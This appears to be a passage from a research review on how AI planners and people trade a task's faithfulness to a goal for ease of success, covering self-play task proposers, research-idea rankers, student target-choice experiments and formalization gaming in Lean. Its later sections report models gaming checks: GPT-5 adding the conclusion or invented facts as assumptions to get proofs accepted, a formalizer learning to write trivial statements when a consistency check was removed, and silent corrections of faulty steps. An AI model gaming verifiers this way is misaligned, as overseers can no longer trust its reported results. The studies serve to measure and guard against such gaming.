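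Creus Castanyer and colleagues blame the collapse on using one network as both proposer and solver. The network learned to write programs that it could reliably format correctly and solve. The penalties may have contributed, because the proposer earns 0 for a trivial program but loses a point for a broken one. The collapse didn't happen when they gave the proposer and solver separate sets of trainable weights, so that the proposer's reward depended on a different solver's failures. With four proposers and four solvers, the programs grew more complex throughout training.

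Their single-model version may exaggerate the problem in the original. They trained only small add-ons to a fixed model, and the result scored 17.3 on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems. The comparable model that Zhao and colleagues trained in full scored 31.7. Zhao and colleagues also describe varied proposals, including string puzzles and a program for the area of a triangle, but they saw some trivial ones too. When they asked the model to build new programs out of old ones, it often wrote programs that just returned the old program's answer.

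Other planners have drifted in the opposite direction. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that writes practice problems for a solver. Each problem is a simpler relative of a theorem that the solver has failed to prove, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. When the reward depended only on difficulty, the planner learned to write needlessly complicated statements. Late in training, more than 80 per cent of its problems had conclusions that strung alternatives together with "or". These problems were hard enough to earn a reward but didn't help the solver with the original theorems.

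To address this, they multiplied the difficulty reward by a score from a third model, the Guide, which rates each problem on how relevant and cleanly stated it is. Suppose the solver proves a convoluted problem one time in eight, which gives a difficulty reward of 0.875, and the Guide scores it 0.2. Its final reward is 0.875 × 0.2, or about 0.18. A clean, relevant problem that the solver proves half the time, with a Guide score of 0.9, earns 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. Without the Guide, the convoluted problem would earn the higher reward, 0.875 compared with 0.5.

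With the Guide, the share of "or" conclusions stayed close to its level in the original theorems. After 200 rounds, the trained model had solved more of a set of about 3,300 problems than a model nearly a hundred times its size did with four attempts at each. This result relied partly on human judgment, because Bailey and colleagues read the generated problems during a long trial run and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found. The solver also kept attempting the original theorems, so easier problems could help with those theorems but not replace them.

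Researchers also often report a loss of variety. In *OpenSIR*, problems written without a reward for diversity were repetitive and clustered in a few narrow areas. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, propose a diversity measure to address artificially complex theorems as well. The evidence for diversity bonuses is mixed, since Zhao and colleagues tried two and saw no significant difference in performance.

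### Research systems that rank ideas

Automated research systems come closer to choosing a task on someone's behalf. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes an early one that proposes machine-learning projects, runs the experiments and writes papers. The model must rate each of its ideas from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. The instructions also limit it to directions "you can feasibly investigate with the code provided", so feasibility shapes the set of candidates before the model rates anything.

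"Feasibility" can mean different things. The judging instructions in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) define a feasible hypothesis as one whose variables people can measure and test. A judge who follows them will mark down an important idea that is hard to measure. In a benchmark that *SciDER* (2026) uses, feasibility depends on how influential an idea's references are, which favours well-studied topics.

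*DiscoveryRSI* (2026) sets a broader standard, under which a good hypothesis addresses an uncertainty that matters and comes with a feasible investigation and a rule for deciding the outcome. Hypotheses from the system trained on this standard matched later published research 6.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for GPT-6 and 2.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5. A match shows that researchers took up a similar question. But researchers also favour questions they have data for, so a system could score well by learning the same preference.

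Some systems try to predict results directly. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model can predict which of two research ideas will do better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of early 2025, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing. A system trained for this task reached 63.6 per cent accuracy, and the paper suggests using it to rank ideas in automated research.

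Even that accuracy is useful when there are many ideas to choose from. If predictions and results follow the joint normal model used earlier, picking the better of two ideas 63.6 per cent of the time implies a correlation of about 0.41. The top-ranked idea out of a hundred would then perform about one standard deviation better than average. But such a ranker predicts only success, so it would put a trivial project first if that project's predicted score were high enough.

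Demand for such rankers will probably grow because testing ideas is expensive. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) notes that another system, DeepScientist, generated about 5,000 distinct ideas, of which only 21 led to real innovations. The paper calls for better ways to discard weak ideas before testing them.

### What happened when people carried out the ideas

Ratings given before an experiment can be badly wrong. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), reviewers first rated ideas from language models higher than ideas from human experts. Expert researchers then carried out ideas from both groups, and reviewers judged the finished work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports how the average scores changed.

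| Reviewers' rating | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Of these measures, expected effectiveness is the closest to predicted success. The AI ideas led 6.00 to 4.83 before the experiments and trailed 4.13 to 4.78 afterwards. The later difference was not statistically significant, but the much larger fall in the AI ideas' score was.

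The optimizer's curse could explain part of the fall. The AI system generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament, so the ideas that reached the reviewers had survived strong selection. The reviewers gave their own scores, but if polished descriptions raised both their scores and the ranking model's, both would overrate the winners. Human experts didn't each choose from thousands of ideas. Another reason is that reviewers can look at a finished project's results but have to speculate about a proposal's.

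The fall shows that predicted success was unreliable, but the study doesn't measure whether the AI ideas were easier or less faithful to the researchers' goals. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) gives a similar warning about novelty, citing work showing that ideas judged more novel tend to fare worse in hindsight. Its own experiments use hypotheses about two benchmarks for which every result is already in a table, which gives a firm measure of truth.

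### How the scoring rules compare

These systems differ in what they score and also in what they leave out before scoring begins.

| What the system scores | Examples | What scores highest | What limits the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success alone | The trained ranker of research ideas | The idea expected to do best on benchmarks | Benchmarks must exist |
| Success with usefulness | SayCan | A useful step the robot can probably complete | The robot must already have the skill |
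| Separate ratings, including feasibility | The AI Scientist | The instructions set no formula | The supplied code must be enough |
| Intermediate difficulty | Absolute Zero, R-Zero, OpenSIR | A task the solver gets right some of the time | Absolute Zero needs tasks that Python can check |
| Intermediate difficulty with relevance | Bailey and colleagues' system | A hard but solvable problem related to the target | Lean must be able to check the proof |

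Only the idea ranker fits premise 4 exactly, and its developers proposed it as a component for other systems. SayCan and the system by Bailey and colleagues both include a term for faithfulness, and there is good reason to think each would do badly without it. Designers of working planners seem to have recognised the danger of scoring tasks by success alone, at least when the failures were easy to see. It is easier to notice that a robot keeps trying to put down an object it isn't holding than that a research project is answering a slightly less important question.

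A scoring rule determines which of the scored candidates the planner chooses, but not which candidates it generates or how accurate their scores are. Training can also produce behaviour that the rule seems to prevent. For example, Absolute Zero's reward seems to discourage trivial tasks, but the version that Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained ended up proposing them.

These planners also make a different kind of choice from the hospital's analysts. SayCan picks steps to carry out an instruction a person has already given, and Absolute Zero picks exercises for training. Bailey and colleagues' planner writes easier versions of a given problem, but the original remains the target. The hospital's analysts had no such safeguard once they chose to predict cost.

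## Experiments with people choosing what to predict or explore

AI planners follow scoring rules set by their designers, but people have to decide for themselves how to weigh a problem's ease against its faithfulness to the original goal. Researchers have studied this in a task where students chose what a model should predict and in a game where players decided where to search for gems.

### Students choose a target for a model

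In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) asked 48 students to imagine they were data scientists in a university's student affairs office during the COVID-19 pandemic. In one task, the office wanted to find students with mental health problems and offer them therapy, and in the other, it wanted to find students whose academic performance had dropped and offer them tutoring. All 48 had taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning, and 33 had applied it to real problems.

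Participants built a target from ten yes-or-no outcomes in a survey of students. For the mental health task, the outcomes ranged from frequent worry about one's mental health to frequent hand-washing and online grocery shopping. Participants could use one outcome or join two with "or", which allowed 10 single targets and 45 pairs. The participant was the planner, these 55 targets were the candidate set, and a simple statistical model (logistic regression) was the solver.

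Each person did both tasks, using a different version of the software for each, and had up to 15 minutes per task. Each of the four versions had 24 users.

| Version | Order of the suggested targets | Scores a participant could see |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | No list | Performance, after building a target |
| Relevance first | Most relevant at the top | Relevance in the list, performance after opening a target |
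| Performance first | Easiest to predict at the top | Performance |
| Pareto front | Best combinations at the top | Both |

A target is on the *Pareto front* if no other target is better on one score without being worse on the other. The software gave these targets five stars and the rest fewer.

Even the version without recommendations showed people how well the model could predict each target, so we can't tell from the experiment what they would have chosen without seeing performance figures.

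Performance here meant *sensitivity*, the share of students who fit the target that the model flags. If 100 students in the test data wash their hands frequently and the model flags 75 of them, its sensitivity is 0.75, whether or not any of them needs therapy.

Relevance was harder to measure. The software used a language model to turn the wording of each target and of the goal into lists of numbers, then calculated how similar each target's list was to the goal's. To check these scores, Guo and colleagues had four other students compare pairs of targets and say which was more relevant. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On mental health, the scores agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another (0.44 versus 0.45). On academic performance, the scores agreed with the students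 somewhat better than the students agreed with one another (0.64 versus 0.49).

The participants also compared pairs of targets before making their choices, which gave a second measure of relevance. Guo and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model to combine these judgments into a strength for each target. If one target has strength 3 and another has strength 1, the model predicts that people will judge the first more relevant three times out of four.

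### The pull of the visible score

Participants who saw only performance figures chose targets that were easier to predict and less relevant to the goal. The table gives the gaps between versions as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Sensitivity | Relevance by text similarity | Relevance by participants' judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
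| Performance first, compared with relevance first | +0.84 | −1.33 | −0.78 |
| Performance first, compared with Pareto front | +1.13 | −1.34 | −0.84 |
| No recommendations, compared with Pareto front | +0.84 | −1.16 | −0.75 |

These are large differences for a change of display. All are statistically significant except the last one in the bottom row (*p* = 0.066).

Guo and colleagues use the term *performance bias* for this tendency to favour targets that a model predicts well, even when they fit the goal less well. It appeared even among participants who received no recommendations. On average, they began with highly relevant targets and then drifted towards ones with higher sensitivity. They saw a performance score for each new target almost at once, so they could keep trying for a better score. Guo and colleagues suggest that when each test takes longer, people may not get beyond the relevant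 targets they try first.

Participants who worked from the performance ranking moved the other way. They started among the easiest targets and looked at increasingly relevant ones, but stayed in the high-performance region. So they did care about relevance and, contrary to premise 4, didn't simply take the target at the top of the list.

The participants don't seem to have noticed the difference in their choices. In every version, they rated their final target "moderately relevant" on average and reported giving relevance and performance similar importance. Their satisfaction and confidence didn't differ significantly either. So a planner's report that it considered the goal may reveal little about how faithful its choice is to that goal.

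Some interviews suggest how this could happen. One participant changed a choice after noticing that other targets had higher sensitivity, and on reflection decided that "there's a reason that this could be relevant". People can easily find some connection between most survey answers and mental health. Eighteen participants said that the rankings or stars had biased their selections.

### Showing relevance as a number

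The experiment's remedy was to display the relevance score. Participants using the relevance-first version still tried to raise performance but mostly avoided targets with low relevance. The Pareto version, which showed both scores side by side, had a similar effect and seemed to take less work. With it, participants examined an average of 8.5 different targets, compared with 14.8 when they had no recommendations. They also took less time (286 seconds against 402), though that difference could be due to chance.

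Of the 24 people who used the Pareto version, 18 preferred it to the other version they tried, while only 4 of 24 preferred having no recommendations. But six participants felt more in control without a list, and some began to doubt a choice they thought sensible because it had only four stars.

Guo and colleagues attribute performance bias to the ease of comparing numbers. Sensitivity is a single figure, while judging relevance takes thought. They add that people may trust a machine's figure more than their own judgment, and they compare the bias to the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where looking is easiest.

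But an unbiased person might behave in much the same way. Like the careful planner described earlier, they might lean towards solvability only because their estimates of faithfulness are rough. The relevance score would improve those estimates, so they would choose more relevant targets even though their values hadn't changed.

The questionnaire can't separate these explanations, because an unbiased planner would also report the same values in every version. The participant who found reasons for a high-scoring target seems more likely to have been biased. Under either explanation, better information about relevance should help, but telling people to care more about relevance might not. The displayed score is also a proxy, so it could become unreliable if people optimise for it.

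### How much the student experiment can show

Guo and colleagues used the relevance score both to help participants and to measure how well they did. Participants who could see the score had an easy way to do well on it, so the gaps in text similarity probably overstate the benefit. The participants' own judgments are a fairer test, and the gaps shrink by more than a third when those are used instead. The evidence against the performance ranking still holds on this measure, but the evidence that people do badly without recommendations is weaker because that gap is no longer statistically significant.

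Guo and colleagues also designed the experiment so that more relevant outcomes were harder to predict (*r* was negative, in the notation used earlier). The mental health data already had this pattern, and they picked ten outcomes that preserved it. They couldn't find a similar set for academic performance, so they reused the mental health data under new names, giving more relevant names to outcomes that were harder to predict. The results therefore show how people choose when ease and relevance conflict, but not how often such conflicts occur.

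A less relevant target is not always a worse choice. Guo and colleagues give the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors would like a warning 12 hours ahead, but a model that gives a reliable warning 3 or 6 hours ahead may help more patients. The participants were not told how to weigh the two aims, and nobody measured how much good a model trained on their target would do. In an extreme case the harm is obvious, because an office that used predictions of online grocery shopping to decide who needs therapy would offer it to the wrong students.

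Guo and colleagues leave open whether experts, who know more about what makes a model useful, might be less swayed by a high score than students are. According to interviews in *Measurement as Bricolage*, working data scientists do sometimes switch to another target when the first proves hard to predict.

An earlier study, also called *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2025), avoids two of these problems. Twenty students built targets from 52 survey outcomes, with no artificial relabelling, and their judgments were the only measure of relevance. Each student worked once from a list ranked by performance and once by picking outcomes unaided, with performance shown afterwards.

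They had expected the ranked list to improve performance without reducing relevance, because people would reject irrelevant suggestions. Performance did rise, from 0.737 to 0.773 on the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. But the targets students chose with the list covered only 45 per cent of the relevant themes in the survey, compared with 57 per cent when they picked the outcomes themselves. Three other measures of relevance also fell, though the drops were not statistically significant. The students still found it easier to reach a target they were satisfied with when they used the list.

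The two studies differ on what people do unaided. In the smaller one, students who picked their own outcomes drifted towards performance for about five steps and then turned back towards relevance, while people in the larger one kept drifting. The size of the candidate set may explain this. A person can try many of the larger study's 55 targets in a few minutes and find the easy ones, but the smaller study's 52 outcomes can be combined in far too many ways for that. Only the software searched widely enough there to show people many high-scoring targets. If this is right, performance bias does more damage when a planner can easily test many framings, which fits the earlier arithmetic on selection pressure.

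### Searching for gems under a streetlight

People can also settle for the wrong option when they fully understand the goal. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* begins with a model in which several people choose twice among projects of low, medium or high value. After the first choice, everyone learns the value of each project that anyone tried and can switch to the best of them. People who choose the same project each get its full value.

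The paper gives an example with five people and five projects. Each project has a 70 per cent chance of a low value (0), a 10 per cent chance of a medium value (6) and a 20 per cent chance of a high value (15). If nobody knows any project's value at the start, the five people try one project each and average 3.6 in the first period. In the second, they all move to the best project found, which has a high value about two times in three. Each person gets an average total of 14.6 over the two periods.

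Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. Taking it twice earns 12. Exploring alone and then taking the better of the two known projects earns only 11.4 on average, so nobody wants to be the only explorer. If four people explored the four unknown projects while the fifth stayed with the known one, the explorers would average 14.9 and the fifth person 17.3, all more than 12. But any one of the four could raise their own average to 16.4 by staying with the known project while the other three explored. Everyone reasons this way, so nobody explores, and each person ends up 2.6 worse off on average because of information that was true.

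This is *free-riding*, because each person wants the results of exploration but would rather somebody else did the exploring. It occurs only when the known project is good enough to tempt individuals but not so good that the group should settle for it.

To test the model, the researchers ran an online game with participants recruited in Vienna. Groups of five searched five mountains, each hiding a topaz, a ruby or a diamond. A topaz was worth 1 to 3 points, a ruby 6 or 7, and a diamond 11 to 12, and players knew the exact values and the odds. In some rounds, they also knew from the start what one mountain contained. The main version had 120 players and 480 rounds.

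| Known at the start | Unknown mountains explored | Rounds where the group found a diamond, if there was one | Group's earnings as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 73% |
| One topaz | 89% | 100% | 75% |
| One ruby | 45% | 46% | 68% |
| One diamond | 3% | 100% | 99% |

Knowing a ruby's location cut the rate of breakthroughs by more than half. Players with this knowledge earned more in the first period than players who knew nothing, but they lost more than they had gained in the second period, when they had fewer discoveries to draw on. Knowing a topaz's location did no harm, because players avoided the mountain that held it.

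The players still explored more than the model predicts, since perfectly self-interested and risk-neutral players would never look for a diamond once they knew of a ruby. More risk-averse players were more likely to take the ruby.

Competition weakened the effect. When only the first three players to choose a mountain could earn anything from it, knowing about a ruby lowered the breakthrough rate by about 24 percentage points, though this result was only borderline statistically significant. When only the first player could earn anything, the effect disappeared, because players had to spread out anyway.

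### Early leads in genetics

The same paper looks for this pattern in research on the genes behind human diseases. By 1982, researchers studying Tangier disease, which causes extremely low HDL cholesterol, had a moderately promising lead in the gene APOA1. Research concentrated on that lead, and scientists didn't identify the true cause, mutations in the gene ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, an inherited bowel disease, found only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found the responsible gene in 1991.

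To see whether this holds more generally, the researchers used DisGeNET, a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. They counted scores in the top 10 per cent as breakthroughs and scores between the 60th and 90th percentiles as medium leads. They then compared diseases whose best lead before 2000 was medium with those that had only weak leads, adjusting for disease type and number of publications.

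The 16-percentage-point drop in the chance of a breakthrough, mentioned earlier, matches the result for diseases with more than 25 publications. The main analysis, which includes less-studied diseases, gives a drop of about 11 points. Including still more of them reduces it to 4 points, which could be due to chance. The drop also nearly vanishes if the early period ends in 1995 instead of 2000, or if only the top 5 per cent of scores count as breakthroughs. The chance of a breakthrough falls in each case, but the size of the drop depends heavily on these choices.

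The evidence on exploration is steadier. After the first medium lead for a disease, the number of new genes that researchers explored per paper fell by about a quarter of its average. As in the game, competition seemed to help. A medium lead lowered the chance of a breakthrough by about 17 percentage points among the diseases with the fewest researchers, but had no clear effect among those with the most.

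A disease with only medium leads may have no strong gene to find. To get closer to cause and effect, the researchers used the fact that scientists tend to study a gene earlier if mice have a version of it, because experiments on mice are cheaper. For some diseases, more of these convenient genes happen to be medium leads. This method gives a much larger effect, of about 60 points, but the problem partly remains, because a disease whose convenient genes are mostly medium leads has fewer strong ones among them, so there may be less to discover. When the researchers looked only at diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019, the estimated delay from a medium lead fell from 1.7 years to 0.7 and was no longer statistically significant.

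Even if we accept the genetics results in full, they support only part of the argument about planners. They fit the idea that people favour an option whose success they can already estimate, but they don't show people misreading the goal. The gem hunters didn't mistake one gem for another, and their scores measured exactly what they wanted. In the model, the group loses because each person gets only part of the benefit of exploring.

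A single planner running all five searches would have nobody to free-ride on. With the paper's example numbers, it would assign four searchers to the unknown projects and one to the known project, for an average of 15.4 each instead of 12. Free-riding would return if many planners worked separately and shared their results, as research groups do.

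## Experiments with AI systems that state a problem and then prove it

In the student experiments, a target's predictability was a matter of degree, and nobody could say exactly how relevant the target was. Formal proof is a cleaner test because Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it.

Most problems start out in English, though, and need to be translated into a language in which a computer can check proofs. This translation is called a *formalization*. Lean can check that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the English. A model that writes the statement and the proof is both planner and solver, and it can get a proof accepted by changing the problem.

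### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Suppose a model has two premises, "every nurse on the ward speaks Spanish" and "Ana speaks Spanish", and has to decide whether Ana is a nurse on the ward. The conclusion doesn't follow, because Ana might be a patient. But the model can still produce a valid proof if it changes the premises.

| Assumptions in the formal version | Can it prove that Ana is a nurse? | What changed |
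|---|---|---|
| Every nurse speaks Spanish. Ana speaks Spanish. | No | Nothing |
| Everyone who speaks Spanish is a nurse. Ana speaks Spanish. | Yes | The first premise now runs backwards |
| Both original premises, and Ana is a nurse. | Yes | The conclusion has become an assumption |
| Both original premises, and Ana doesn't speak Spanish. | Yes | The assumptions contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction |

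Lean would accept the last three proofs, since each conclusion really does follow from the assumptions above it.

Translation errors can make a statement easier to prove or impossible to prove. *Mathesis* (2025), a paper on proving theorems from English statements, gives an example of each. One faulty translation included the goal as an assumption, so it was provable but circular. Another got the range of a sum wrong, which made the statement unprovable. A model that is just bad at translating should make both kinds of error, while selection for provability should favour the errors that make a statement easier to prove.

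*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) uses the term *formalization gaming* only for translation errors that allow a proof a faithful translation would not. The definition depends on the outcome, so it applies whether or not the model intended the error.

### Little sign of gaming in one pass

Kim and colleagues gave 303 logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, two leading models of 2025. They found no systematic gaming when a model wrote the formalization and the proof in a single pass. Models that couldn't find a proof mostly reported failure instead of forcing one. This is evidence against the argument that AI planners may favour solvable problems over the right ones, because a model that chose its statements only for provability could have produced a proof every time.

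The experiment used 203 problems from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. In the *baseline* condition, the model decided whether the conclusion was true, false or uncertain. In the *directed* condition, the instructions named an answer, and the model had to prove it or report failure. Each problem was run twice in this condition, once with "true" as the required answer and once with "false".

Kim and colleagues designed the *nudged* condition to tempt the models. It was like the directed condition, but it included a warning that "a straightforward literal translation of the premises may not be sufficient" and left out the worked example of reporting failure. In every condition, the model received Lean's error messages and had up to three attempts. The researchers ran everything three times.

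In the FOLIO problems, 72 conclusions follow from their premises, 62 contradict them, and 69 are uncertain. A perfect translator and prover would therefore fail to prove "true" on 65 per cent of the problems and "false" on 69 per cent. GPT-5 reported failure on 66 and 72 per cent respectively in the directed condition, and on 62 and 68 per cent in the nudged condition, where the instructions encouraged it to find a way round failure. Its failure rates were close to the correct ones in both conditions.

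The next table counts FOLIO proofs that Lean accepted but that gave a wrong definite answer. The last row comes from a separate two-stage version of the experiment.

| Condition | Attempts per model | Wrong answers, GPT-5 | Wrong answers, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 609 | 21 | 20 |
| Directed | 1,218 | 40 | 38 |
| Nudged | 1,218 | 59 | 40 |
| Two-stage | 609 | 111 | 72 |

A third model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged 124 of the one-pass errors across both collections and found that the formalization was a faithful translation in 95. In those cases, the answer key may have been wrong, the English may have been ambiguous, or the judge may have missed a translation error.

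The nudge may have had some effect. The judge found 17 of 49 errors unfaithful in the nudged condition, compared with 12 of 75 in the other two. But the numbers are small, and because the nudged condition changed both the hint and the examples, we can't tell which mattered.

Running each problem in both directions gave another check. If a model can prove a conclusion both true and false, either its two translations differ or the premises contradict each other. On FOLIO this happened with 7 to 11 problems per model and condition. But eight FOLIO problems contained errors themselves, mostly contradictory premises (one includes the premises that James works in the lab and that he doesn't). Excluding those eight, GPT-5 proved four conclusions both true and false in the nudged condition and none in the directed one, and DeepSeek-R1 had none in either.

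These checks can miss unfaithful translations, especially when the final answer happens to be right. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and the judge didn't flag the change. The experiment also applied little selection pressure, because the models could report failure without penalty, had only three attempts, and received no reward for a proof.

### Fixing the statement before the proof

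In the two-stage version, the model first wrote the formal assumptions and the statement to prove, with a placeholder for the proof. In a second call, the same model received this file and the original English and had to supply the proof. It was instructed not to change the assumptions or the statement, but nothing prevented it from doing so. Kim and colleagues then compared the two files.

GPT-5 added unsupported assumptions in 107 of 909 outputs across the three runs, or about 12 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 altered its assumptions only twice. After setting aside two cases from faulty problems, the judge classified GPT-5's additions as follows.

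| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge missing from the premises | 17 |
| An invented fact | 13 |
| Something that created a contradiction | 12 |
| Another kind of error | 2 |
| Nothing unfaithful, according to the judge | 2 |

GPT-5 seems to have added assumptions mostly after honest attempts had failed. Of the 88 problems where it added an assumption in at least one run, 73 also had a run where it added none. On those 73 problems, it averaged 2.06 second-stage attempts in the runs with additions and 1.31 in the others. This suggests a fallback more than a habit of poor translation, since GPT-5 could often handle the same problem without adding anything.

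The set-up probably contributed, because the second stage couldn't send a bad formalization back for correction and its only worked example was a successful proof. The model could still answer "uncertain", and sometimes did so after adding an illegitimate assumption.

DeepSeek-R1 made its errors earlier, by mistranslating premises in the first stage. Comparing the two files couldn't catch these errors, because the second stage left the faulty translation unchanged. The judge model also missed some of them. Locking the statement in advance therefore didn't make the whole process faithful. Both models also gave wrong answers far more often than they did in one pass.

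### Case 177: medals in Tokyo

One of the FOLIO problems has the premise "The United States won the most medals in Tokyo" and the conclusion that the United States won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games. Because the premise is about a place and the conclusion is about an event, a proof needs a linking rule, such as "if a country won the most medals in the place where an event was held, then it won the most medals at that event".

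GPT-5's first stage kept the distinction, translating the premise as a claim about Tokyo and the conclusion as a claim about the Olympics, but it left out the rule linking them. The second stage couldn't derive the conclusion, so it added the conclusion itself as an assumption instead of the missing rule. Lean accepted the proof, but GPT-5 then answered "uncertain", apparently because it had identified the new assumption as illegitimate.

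DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a claim about the Olympics, which made the premise identical to the conclusion. It wrote in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", but used it anyway. This left nothing to prove in the second stage, and DeepSeek-R1 answered "true".

The answer key lists "true", so DeepSeek-R1 is marked correct and GPT-5 is not. The exercise is supposed to test whether a model can derive the conclusion from the premises, but DeepSeek-R1's translation already included the step from Tokyo to the Tokyo Olympics, which most readers would also make without noticing. A system that selected models by their accuracy on this exercise would favour the less faithful formalization.

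### Bad translation or selection for provability?

An unfaithful statement doesn't by itself show why a model wrote it. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT-5.2 system that had to translate into Lean a claim about sets of matrices closed under multiplication and inverses. Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so a set containing only the zero matrix met every condition in the translation and made the translated claim false. The error made the statement impossible to prove, so it looks like a translation mistake rather than an attempt to make the problem easier. It was also hard to spot, since three human reviewers gave the translation scores of 10, 5 and 2.

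In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of error by corrupting the input. They took 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions and had a language model make a small change to each that should make it invalid. A system then formalized both versions, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute each translation.

| Step in English | A faithful translation is | Failure that the test can detect |
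|---|---|---|
| Valid | Provable | A false statement (*error induction*) |
| Invalid | False | A provable statement (*silent correction*) |

In one example, a step involved an unknown *x* with 3^*x* = 5. The formalizer Kimina treated *x* as a real number when the step was valid, but as a natural number when the step was damaged. No natural number satisfies the equation, so the assumptions could not all be true, which made the false conclusion provable.

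All four specialised formalizers in the study often made silent corrections. Goedel, which handled valid steps best, made the most corrections on the three harder sets of problems. Poor translation alone would not produce this pattern, because the best translator should make fewer errors of both kinds. Cornish and colleagues suspect that the silent corrections are a side effect of training these systems to produce correct Lean. Part of the pattern may also arise because the weaker formalizers more often produced no usable statement, which left them fewer chances to make a silent correction.

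Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made fewer silent corrections. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also more faithful overall than the best specialised system, so good translation doesn't require silent correction.

A model may also restore a damaged statement because it has memorized the original. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, changed single numbers, symbols or steps in well-known problems and asked seven models to formalize the statement and its proof. When they changed a number or symbol in the proof, Gemini 3.1 Pro put the original back in 92 to 96 per cent of the outputs where the judge could tell which version the model had used. ProofBridge and ProofFlow, built to translate proofs, followed such changes more often but still restored the original more than half the time.

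Gemini restored the original in most cases, even when the change was in the statement itself. Gui and colleagues suggest that it recalled or re-derived the problem. This might also explain why it did so much worse here than in *FaithformBench*, although the tasks differ. Gui and colleagues asked for a whole proof, while *FaithformBench* required only a statement.

Neither study fully separates memory from selection for provability, because restoring the original problem usually both matches what the model remembers and makes the statement provable. A better test would change a problem into another that is equally provable. For example, "12 sweets, 4 each, so 3 children" could become "20 sweets, 5 each, so 4 children". If a model still wrote 12, the statement would be no more provable, so memory would be the more likely cause.

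### Changing what the system selects for

Researchers can test selection more directly by keeping the same model and changing what counts as success. *FormaRL* (2025) trained a formalizer with two checks: Lean had to accept the statement's syntax, and a language model had to judge the statement consistent with the original problem. When the researchers removed the consistency check from the reward, the formalizer quickly learned to write the same simple, irrelevant statement for every problem. It had learned to choose the easiest framing, as one would expect from the argument about planners. With both checks in place, the researchers found no evidence of this exploitation.

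Feedback can have a milder effect without any training. Zhang and colleagues had a GPT-5.2 agent translate 227 statements from university textbooks, with and without Lean's error messages. Two language models judged whether each translation was faithful. These are the results when the agent had no other tools:

| Lean feedback | Translations Lean accepted | Judged faithful | Accepted by Lean but not judged faithful |
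|---|---|---|---|
| No | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| Yes | 203 | 127 | 76 |

With feedback, the share of Lean-accepted translations that were faithful fell from 83 to 63 per cent, but the number of faithful translations nearly tripled. Ninety statements gained a faithful translation and eight lost one. Feedback may have led the agent to simplify some statements until they passed. It also let the agent produce valid Lean for harder statements, which are easier to mistranslate, so the lower share doesn't measure selection alone.

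Both experiments concern whether Lean accepts a statement as well formed, not whether it can be proved. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) studied a system that also needed working proofs. The system drafted a formalization and revised it up to five times using feedback from Lean and language-model judges. It kept any revision that brought the proof closer to acceptance, even when the judges reported a new change in meaning.

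The researchers traced five cases, from two collections of mathematics problems, in which a translation lost the original meaning during revision. The system kept three of these translations because the proof had improved, although the judges had flagged the loss in two of them. Five is a small number of cases, and revision usually helped. In a hand-checked sample from one of the collections, revision raised the share of correct outputs from 60 to 76 per cent and made no correct output incorrect.

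When the researchers removed the judges' comparison of each formal statement with its source, the system more often returned wrong answers that passed all the remaining checks. The share of problems where this happened rose from 9.0 to 15.2 per cent on university mathematics and from 10.7 to 28.0 per cent on everyday reasoning.

### The newest models translate far better

Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on the 227 textbook statements, with one attempt each and no tools. GPT-5.2 judged the results.

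| Model, one attempt | Accepted by Lean | Judged faithful by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 83% |

Most of the remaining gap seems to come from the judge, GPT-5.2. The two newest models produced 54 translations that Lean accepted and GPT-5.2 rejected. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these and classified only four as translation errors. The true number is probably a little higher, because the same review had missed about one error in six on earlier cases with human labels. Claude Opus 5.5 was also reviewing some of its own work. But Lean proved that nine pairs of translations meant the same thing, although GPT-5.2 had accepted one translation in each pair and rejected the other.

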